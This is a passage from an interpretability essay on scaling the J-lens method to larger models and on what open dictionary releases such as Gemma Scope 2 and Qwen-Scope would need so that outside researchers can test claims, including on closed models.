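Claims based on the J-lens can extend to larger models because the J-lens needs no dictionary. It requires roughly one backward pass per text for each entry in an activation. For a model whose activations have 5,376 entries, ten texts would take about 54,000 passes and a thousand would take 5.4 million. Nanda notes that ten texts worked almost as well as a thousand in Anthropic's comparisons. He also tried the method on Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 15 times as many parameters as the model in his main replication. With four texts, it took about an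 hour on eight GPUs and seemed to do reasonably well, though he didn't check the results thoroughly.

The results would probably be better than for a real flagship, which is likely to differ more from its sibling in age and training. A claim that fails within the open family would therefore be a poor candidate for testing on the closed model, while one that holds there would still need to be tested.

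### What a release would need

Google DeepMind and the Qwen team could make future suites much more useful for this purpose by planning the test before training the dictionaries. Such a release would need:

- **Matched recipes across sizes.** Dictionaries for every model should use the same text, sites, relative depths and type of penalty, with several widths at each size. Gemma Scope 2 comes fairly close to this. Qwen-Scope changes both the width and the kind of model from one size to another.
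- **Several seeds.** Researchers should be able to check every claim against an independently trained dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 allows this for only a few of its dictionaries.
- **Base and chat pairs.** With both, researchers can tell whether a feature comes from pretraining or from later tuning. At least one chat dictionary should start from random weights, so that the pair doesn't look more alike than it is.
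- **A route for submitting claims.** The developer would need a standard form, a deadline, a stated number of claims that it will test and a commitment to publish each outcome. If it received too many, it could draw a random sample instead of choosing the ones it liked.

Neuronpedia already accepts J-lenses and NLAs from outside contributors. A similar public process for submitting claims would also work for a company without an open sibling, such as Anthropic. Researchers could use the NLA that Anthropic released for Gemma 3 27B to find a feature in that model, write down the prompts and the expected result, and ask Anthropic to run the same test on Claude.
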